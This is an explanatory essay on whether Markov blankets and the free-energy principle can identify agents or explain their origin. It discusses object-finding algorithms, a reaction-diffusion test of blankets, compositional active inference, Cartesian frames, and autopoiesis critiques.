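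In the last demonstration, simulated particles gathered into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grew rotating, tail-like structures. The user allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm gave the membrane a new label when its behaviour changed, although most biologists would say that it was a single object that changed its shape.

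Beck and Ramstead say that their approach removes the need for "arbitrary user-specified boundaries" and that the demonstrations settle the dispute about moving objects empirically. The user no longer draws the boundary, but still chooses what to measure, the maximum number of objects, how many variables each may have, and how many "roles" its parts may play. In the cell simulation, the user allowed one role for each object's boundary and one for its inside, to make the algorithm more likely to find objects that occupy one place.

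The user also imposes the blanket. The model sets the direct influences between η and μ to zero before any fitting, so the algorithm finds the best description that has a blanket. It would return a blanket even for a system without one. These are Pearl blankets in Bruineberg and colleagues' terms. Beck and Ramstead seem content with that, since they deny that their labels have metaphysical significance.

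Beck and Ramstead defend the labels by their usefulness for prediction, but they say that the current algorithm can't predict reliably. It models large-scale dynamics as linear, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. Without new data, its labels soon drift towards carrying no information. They plan to correct both faults with more flexible models. Until then, the main evidence for the labels is that they agree with human intuition.

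### Testing a boundary on self-replicating spots

In the test on the dish of chemicals, Pearson fixed a candidate blanket for each spot and then measured whether it screened the spot's inside from its outside. The candidate was the net flow of feedstock and activator across the spot's edge. The inside was the average activator concentration in the spot's core, and the outside was the average in a surrounding ring 24 grid points wide. These variables follow each spot as it moves. One long run supplied about 96,000 observations of spots, and 2,500 shorter runs served as a check.

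The spots did fairly well on two conditions that Friston associates with blankets. A typical spot moved only about 3% of its radius in the time the chemicals take to relax, so its boundary was stable. The flow changed more slowly than the inside of the spot but no more slowly than the outside, so it is unclear whether the spots meet Friston's condition on relative speed. Feedstock also flowed into every spot and activator out of it, which looks like a division between sensory and active states. But Pearson points out that this follows almost automatically from defining a spot as a region with a lot of activator and little feedstock.

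The inside and outside were not conditionally independent given the flow. Their correlation was −0.24, and taking account of the flow weakened it only to −0.19, removing about 38% of the variance they share. The more sensitive measure, which also detects nonlinear dependence, went up, as the first section described. When Pearson sorted the spots into 20 groups with similar flows, the dependence was stronger in 17 of the groups than in the whole population. Crowding, the spots' sizes and their stage of life did not explain the result.

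The result counts mainly against defining the boundary by flow, because flow is a common effect of the two sides. However, the concentration at the edge also failed to screen the spot from its surroundings. Pearson then added a band of the surrounding field to the blanket and measured how much the inside still depended on what lay beyond the band. As a control, Pearson did the same for patches of equal size with no spot.

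| Dependence (nats), by width of band | No band | 8 grid points | 16 grid points | 24 grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Patches without spots | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The small negative numbers are estimation errors. A band about as thick as a spot's radius (21 points) screens the spot completely, but a thinner band is enough for an empty patch. Any region of a field where chemicals diffuse can have such a blanket, so having one doesn't distinguish a spot from the empty space beside it.

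Pearson reduced each region to an average, but this matters little because discarding information can't create a dependence if the regions are fixed in advance. The test also compares the two sides at a single instant, although blankets may apply to histories.

A test on histories would probably not pick out the spots either. In these equations, the chemicals cross a closed curve only by diffusion, so the full history of both concentrations along the curve and the starting state inside it determine everything that happens inside. Given the history along the curve, inside and outside are independent, apart from any dependence already present at the start. This holds for any closed curve, including one around an empty patch.

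Pearson also constructed a variational free energy for the spots, in which the flow is the observation, the outside is the hidden state, and the inside encodes the belief. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose as a spot prepared to divide and fell afterwards, as one might hope for a living thing. A much simpler quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve (correlation 0.93). One can calculate this free energy whether or not a spot infers anything, so its regular behaviour isn't evidence of inference.

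### Objects or agents?

These methods can find parts of a system that are useful to treat separately, but they don't show which parts are agents. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a rock, which has fairly clear boundaries even though it makes little sense to call it an agent. Beck and Ramstead's example of a well-chosen object is a proton.

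Beck and Ramstead count two objects in the same environment as the same type if their boundaries follow paths with the same statistics, whatever is inside. A robot that works out each response by Bayesian inference and a robot that looks up the same responses in a table would therefore be the same type. This definition has practical advantages, since it captures everything an object does to its surroundings. But Beck and Ramstead deliberately leave out the internal organisation that would show whether the object infers anything, and better data would not remove this limit because it comes from the definition.

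The labels also don't identify which side is the agent. With one object, swapping "internal" and "external" throughout leaves the score unchanged, provided the user has set up both sides the same way. This is why either side's balls can count as the object in the second solution for Newton's cradle.

Occam's razor can even make an agent harder to find. Once the thermostat from the previous section is keeping its room at 2 or 3 degrees, the heating is on whenever the temperature is 2 and off whenever it is 3. A single variable that alternates between two values describes both the thermostat and the room, so the simplest description does not separate them. To see that the thermostat is regulating the room, an observer would have to disturb the temperature and watch the system recover, or know in advance what the thermostat is for.

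## Do stipulated interfaces leave the origin of agents unexplained?

A theory of where agents come from might have to answer any of three questions about a cell in a dish. Why does the cell count as an agent when a droplet of oil beside it doesn't? How does the cell's membrane form, and how does it last when the cell keeps replacing the molecules in it? Why would cells appear in a dish that once held only chemicals? A definition of "agent" could separate cells from droplets perfectly without explaining how either forms.

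Friston's programme has aimed at all three. A chapter of Da Costa's thesis, written with Friston and others, starts with random dynamical systems in general and ends with self-organisation interpreted as "self-assembly, autopoiesis or active inference". (In autopoiesis, a living thing continually remakes the processes it consists of.) Smithe's constructions instead start with an interface and a model already in place.

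### What the modeller puts in

In *Structured Active Inference*, a system counts as an agent if it consists of a generative model and a controller. This definition is reasonable for a robot, because someone built the robot with those parts. We would still need to establish whether it fits a cell, which nobody built.

The framework has operations that change interfaces, but these don't show how a mixture of chemicals could form a boundary and come to have inputs and outputs. A map from one interface to another, as Smithe describes it in *Polynomial Life*, works like the lens that connected the thermostat to its room. The system keeps the same states, and its old update rule still works behind the new interface. Suppose someone fits the eyes from the earlier example into a mask with a lamp that lights whenever they are open. The mask is a new interface, but the eyes needed an interface already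 before anyone could fit it.

Combining systems has the same limitation. Smithe's example is a corporation, whose model one can build from its employees' models. A sketch of morphogenesis, the growth of a body's shape, comes closer to explaining a boundary. Each cell senses the local concentration of a signalling molecule and has a narrow prior centred on the concentration at its proper place. The cells move until the concentrations they sense match their priors, which puts them in the target pattern. Something like this may happen in embryos, but here the modeller gives every cell an interface, a model and a target at the start, and also decides how the cells' positions affect the concentrations.

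Rewiring doesn't explain where agents come from either, since a machine that rewires a system as it runs can only select connections between interfaces that someone has already declared. The compositional approach can therefore show how some agents make up a larger one, but it can't explain why there are any agents.

### What the free-energy principle assumes

The obvious reply is that Friston never derived these things either. In their 2020 reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston and colleagues say a thing is "defined stipulatively" by its Markov blanket, and they stipulate the steady state too. They derive only how the internal states μ and active states a then move, and a way to describe that motion as a change of belief.

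The same pages contain the much bolder claim that "anything that exists" is actively seeking evidence for its existence. This follows only if "exists" means having a blanket and a steady state. The requirement that the blanket arise under sparse coupling protects the principle from counterexamples, because a system that fails the conditions falls outside the theory. For the same reason, the theory can't explain why some systems meet the conditions and others don't.

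The remaining result is that if a system has the right boundary and the right long-run behaviour, we can describe part of it as lowering its surprise. This can be useful, but it doesn't explain how the system arose, just as calculating the force in each beam of a standing bridge doesn't explain how the bridge got there. The step about beliefs is also weaker than it looked in 2020, since Aguilera and colleagues later showed that the average flow is not the same as the motion of the average state.

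The derivation assumes that a system has a long-run density p\*, which determines its usual range of states, so it already assumes that the system returns to that range. Active states appear to keep the system there, but this does little to explain how its boundary lasts.

The steady state is an even worse starting point for explaining why cells appear at all. Suppose a dish holds only chemicals for a month, and then cells form and never die out. The first month makes no difference to an average over unlimited time, so p\* describes the dish only after the cells have formed. If noise sometimes wiped out the cells and they formed again, p\* would give how often the dish contained cells, but not the steps by which they formed.

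Friston tried in 2013 to derive the boundary from short-range forces rather than assume it. This part of the programme would have explained the origin of agents, but the derivation fails in general because sparse coupling doesn't usually produce a Markov blanket between present states.

The two approaches are more alike in practice than in their aims. Friston and colleagues call the derivation on its own "just a theoretical exercise" and say it becomes more interesting when someone writes down a generative model and builds a system that descends its free energy. The priors in that model then define the steady state. A researcher who uses the principle this way is doing what Smithe's modeller does, and can acknowledge this without giving anything up.

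### Does the conditional result have any content?

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that some of its proponents agree. Byrnes argues that the principle, like any theorem, follows from its premises, and that these amount to something like "it's a thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity". Anything one can derive from the principle can also be derived directly from those premises.

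That alone wouldn't make the free-energy principle useless. Byrnes compares it with Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. Proving from scratch that a molecule floating alone in space conserves its angular momentum would be no easier than proving Noether's theorem first. Byrnes has yet to find a claim about the brain's algorithms that the free-energy principle simplifies in this way.

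Thermostats provide an example of the opposite. Suppose two thermostats, set to 20 and 22 degrees, share a heater that runs only when both call for heat. Anyone who thinks of them as feedback controllers can see that the room will stay near 20 degrees, and near 22 if either thermostat alone can start the heater. Byrnes bets that people who think of the system as "predicting" a constant temperature would find such questions much harder. (Wiring diagrams do well here, because the two arrangements differ only in the function that combines the thermostats' outputs.)

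A case that Byrnes raises in the comments matters more for the origin of agents. In it, a very simple organism evolves in a perfectly uniform environment. The organism has nothing to learn about its surroundings and no machinery for learning, yet the free-energy principle applies to it. The principle therefore can't imply that organisms learn about their environments. That conclusion requires a further assumption about the organism.

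*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (Leventov, 2023) defends the principle as a general framework, valuable mainly for organising more specific theories of intelligence and agency. Leventov also thinks it unfair to judge the theory by work from before 2022, when the version about trajectories removed the need for a steady state. Leventov cites DishBrain as a success. In this experiment, Kagan and colleagues connected living neurons in a dish to a simulation of the video game *Pong* and used ideas from active inference to decide how to stimulate them. They reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions.

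DishBrain is a good reply to the charge that the theory never helps anyone, since it is evidence that active inference can lead to experiments. It is not evidence for the derivation of agents from physics, because the experimenters supplied the inputs and outputs themselves when they connected the neurons to the game through an array of electrodes.

In the trajectory version, the internal path encodes beliefs about the external path over the same period, not about the future, so Leventov also concedes that the principle isn't itself a theory of agency and doesn't have to explain where an agent's goals come from. Active inference is such a theory, but on this view it is "merely inspired by" the principle and takes goals as a prior assumption. If that is right, a declared goal in Smithe's framework is no more of an evasion than a goal in active inference generally.

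### A canonical model for every system

Smithe still pursues the stronger claim. An inference doctrine turns a statistical model into a dynamical system. Smithe conjectures that a rule also exists in the other direction, giving each system a canonical model that it can be read as using, and that this rule is left adjoint to some doctrine. *Polynomial Life* describes this as ongoing research, and *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* explains why it would matter.

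Rounding up is a simple example of an adjoint. For any number x and any whole number n,

(x rounded up) ≤ n exactly when x ≤ n.

If x is 3.2, both sides are true when n is 4, 5, 6 and so on, and false when n is 3 or below. Rounding up is the only way of turning numbers into whole numbers that satisfies this condition for every x and n. Mathematicians call it the left adjoint of the operation that treats a whole number as an ordinary number.

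In Smithe's conjecture, models take the place of whole numbers and systems take the place of numbers in general. Arrows replace the sign ≤. An arrow between two systems is a function between their states that respects how they run, and an arrow between two models is a function between their hidden causes that preserves the predictions. Write D for the doctrine and L for the conjectured rule. For every system S and model M, there should be a one-to-one correspondence between

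arrows from L(S) to M, and arrows from S to D(M).

To relate S to a system built from any model, it would then be enough to relate L(S) to that model. As with rounding, the condition would determine L(S) up to relabelling.

At present, someone who wants to treat a system as making inferences has to choose a model for it. A proof would remove that choice, because the adjunction would determine the model. Smithe writes that this would be an important step towards establishing that the free-energy principle is universal, or towards finding the conditions that any successor must meet.

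Even so, a canonical model might describe its system badly. Rounding up assigns 4 to 3.01, although 3 is much closer. Similarly, L would assign a model to every system it covered, including ones that infer nothing. The adjunction would also provide an arrow from S to D(L(S)), the system that the doctrine builds from S's canonical model. If S and D(L(S)) were essentially the same, there would be a good case that S performs the inference. Comparing them would be a better test than asking whether S has a blanket.

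The canonical model would also depend on the doctrine. As in the thermometer example, two models can give the same update rule under different step sizes, so the choice of doctrine would still determine how confident the system is taken to be.

Smithe expects the adjunction to respect interfaces, so each system would have its interface before L gives it a model. A proof of the adjunction could help explain why a system counts as an agent, but it would not explain how the system's boundary forms.

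No proof seems to have appeared by December 2026. Smithe hopes this line of work will eventually describe all dynamics as inference and "imbue much of physics with an *élan vital*", the vital force that some philosophers once thought distinguished living things. If all dynamics were inference, performing inference would no longer distinguish a cell from anything else.

### Every division at once

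Virgo and colleagues' theorem requires an observer to choose the agent, the goal and how the agent achieves it. They suggest that studying every possible choice together might remove the observer, and they think category theory would suit this work.

The number of possible divisions is a problem even in small systems. The thermostat and room from the earlier example have eight combined states. There are 840 ways to treat these as combinations of a two-valued part and a four-valued part, and only one of them separates the thermostat from the temperature. Pearson's dish of chemicals has about two million variables, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups has more than 600,000 digits. That is too many to list, so one would need some structure that relates the divisions.

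Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames provide one. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a frame consists of a set of acts open to an agent, a set of states the environment could be in, and a rule that gives the world resulting from each combination. If the "world" is just the next temperature, the thermostat and its room give this frame:

| | Room at 1 | Room at 2 | Room at 3 | Room at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
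| **Heater on** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Heater off** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An arrow from one frame to another sends the first agent's acts forward to the second agent's acts, and the second environment's states back to the first environment's states, so that the resulting worlds agree. A thermostat whose heater is stuck on has only the top row. There is an arrow from the broken thermostat's frame to the working one's, because the working thermostat can do everything the broken one can. There is no arrow back. All the frames over a given set of worlds form a category, which mathematicians had already studied as Chu spaces. One can therefore compare possible agents without first deciding which of them is real.

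Virgo and colleagues' suggestion needs this kind of structure, but the structure doesn't pick out any agents. Exchanging the rows and columns of the table gives another frame, in which the room is the agent and the thermostat is its environment. A frame also describes a single joint choice, without memory, so it can't represent something that persists. And the category contains far more than the ways of dividing one actual system. Two acts, four environmental states and four worlds give 65,536 possible tables, nearly all of them unrelated to how this heater works. Someone would have to find the frames that fit a given system's dynamics and then show that a few of them are special.

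Virgo and colleagues mention two other ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to score the choices numerically, as Beck and Ramstead do when they prefer the division with the simplest description. The other is to argue from biology that some goals are more fundamental than others. An organism must maintain itself whatever else it does, so its good set might be all the states in which it still exists.

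### Making a boundary and keeping it

It is hard to define mathematically what it means for a system to maintain itself. Smithe considers giving a system the target "maintain my morphology", but this appears to be self-referential because the system's prior would have to refer to the system itself. Smithe finds no immediately clear way to encode it. One possibility is to add a configuration that represents dissolution and give it a very low prior probability, so that the system acts to avoid it. The modeller would then have listed in advance every configuration the system can take, including its dissolution. Virgo and colleagues also leave a mathematical account of autopoiesis outside the scope of their paper.

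The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced autopoiesis. Varela and others later developed it into the enactive approach, which treats mind as something living bodies do in dealing with their surroundings. A system is autopoietic if its processes continually regenerate the network of processes that produces them and, in doing so, mark the system off as a distinct unit. For instance, a cell's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals the metabolism needs.

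Supporters of the free-energy principle have often said that it covers the idea of self-production or improves on it. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) argue that these supporters have mistaken persistence for self-production. A crystal growing in a saturated solution organises itself, holds together and lasts, but it doesn't regenerate the processes that made it. In Friston's derivation too, nothing needs regenerating once the system reaches its steady state, with the blanket "just being there by assumption". The three note that Friston seems to have seen the difficulty in 2013, when he wrote that telling a living thing from a petrified stone takes more than low entropy.

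They also reject the 2021 claim by Ramstead and others that a Markov blanket is a statistical version of operational closure. A system has operational closure if each of its processes depends on at least one other and helps to sustain at least one other. In living things this arrangement is precarious, meaning the processes would run down without one another. Closure restricts which processes keep which others going, but doesn't require outside influences to pass through a boundary. For example, X-rays can damage a cell's DNA without acting through the membrane, and the cell remains operationally closed as long as it survives.

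Counting the DNA as a sensory state, because something external acts on it directly, would not save the blanket. Radiation can strike any molecule in the cell, so the same reasoning would leave no internal states. And having a blanket doesn't require self-production, as the empty patches in Pearson's dish show. The two properties seem independent, and closure comes much closer to explaining how a cell keeps its boundary.

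Di Paolo and colleagues also object that a steady state has a fixed pattern of probabilities, whereas an organism's developmental history changes what it can do and sometimes which variables are needed to describe it. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested treating an insect's whole life cycle, including metamorphosis, as a single way of minimising free energy. They reply that switches between different ways of living would then have to occur with steady long-run frequencies. That might be true of switches between routine activities, but not of learning to drive.

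This objection is strong against the steady-state version of the principle but weaker against the trajectory version, which appeared in the same year and drops the steady-state assumption. But the trajectory version still starts with a fixed list of variables. So does a declared interface, even though its available inputs can change as the system runs. To model a child who will later learn to drive, the modeller would have to include the pedals and steering wheel among the possible configurations from birth. Di Paolo and colleagues do not claim that the free-energy principle could never be extended to cover such cases.

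Some researchers who use Markov blankets now accept a more modest role for them. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes cells with their own blankets inside an organism with a larger one, but it attributes the formation of these boundaries to autopoiesis and self-organisation. The blankets describe the boundaries that these processes generate.

*A Matter of Time*, by Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson (June 2026), makes this order of explanation a rule. Before using blankets, one must show that a system produces and repairs the things that control its own processes, as a cell makes the enzymes that drive its reactions. They argue that starting from the blanket presupposes the organisation it was meant to identify.

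López-Díaz and Gershenson also require more of an agent than self-maintenance. This seems right, because even a candle flame maintains itself to some extent, as its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns. They draw on the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between systems that merely maintain themselves and systems that can switch to another way of doing so when conditions change. A flame that is running out of wax can't look for more. On their account, an agent has internal states that anticipate what will keep it going, and it uses them to change how it interacts with its surroundings.

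López-Díaz and Gershenson propose ways to test for this. For a slime mould, a single cell that finds food without a nervous system, a researcher would check whether its internal calcium rhythms help to predict its movements better than present stimuli do. The researcher would then disturb those rhythms while leaving the external chemical gradients unchanged. If the slime mould's adaptive behaviour broke down, this would show that the rhythms contribute to it. They call this programme preliminary, and their expected results for different systems are hypotheses rather than measurements.

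In one of those systems, reported by Katla and colleagues in 2025, light starts a reaction in which polymers form and assemble into small closed compartments. Feedback between the growth and breakdown of the polymers, together with chemical gradients across the compartment walls, leads the compartments to grow and reproduce. Chemistry explains how a boundary forms here where there was none, without a Markov blanket or a declared interface. López-Díaz and Gershenson nonetheless expect the compartments to score low on their tests of agency, because nothing inside them appears to anticipate what will sustain them.
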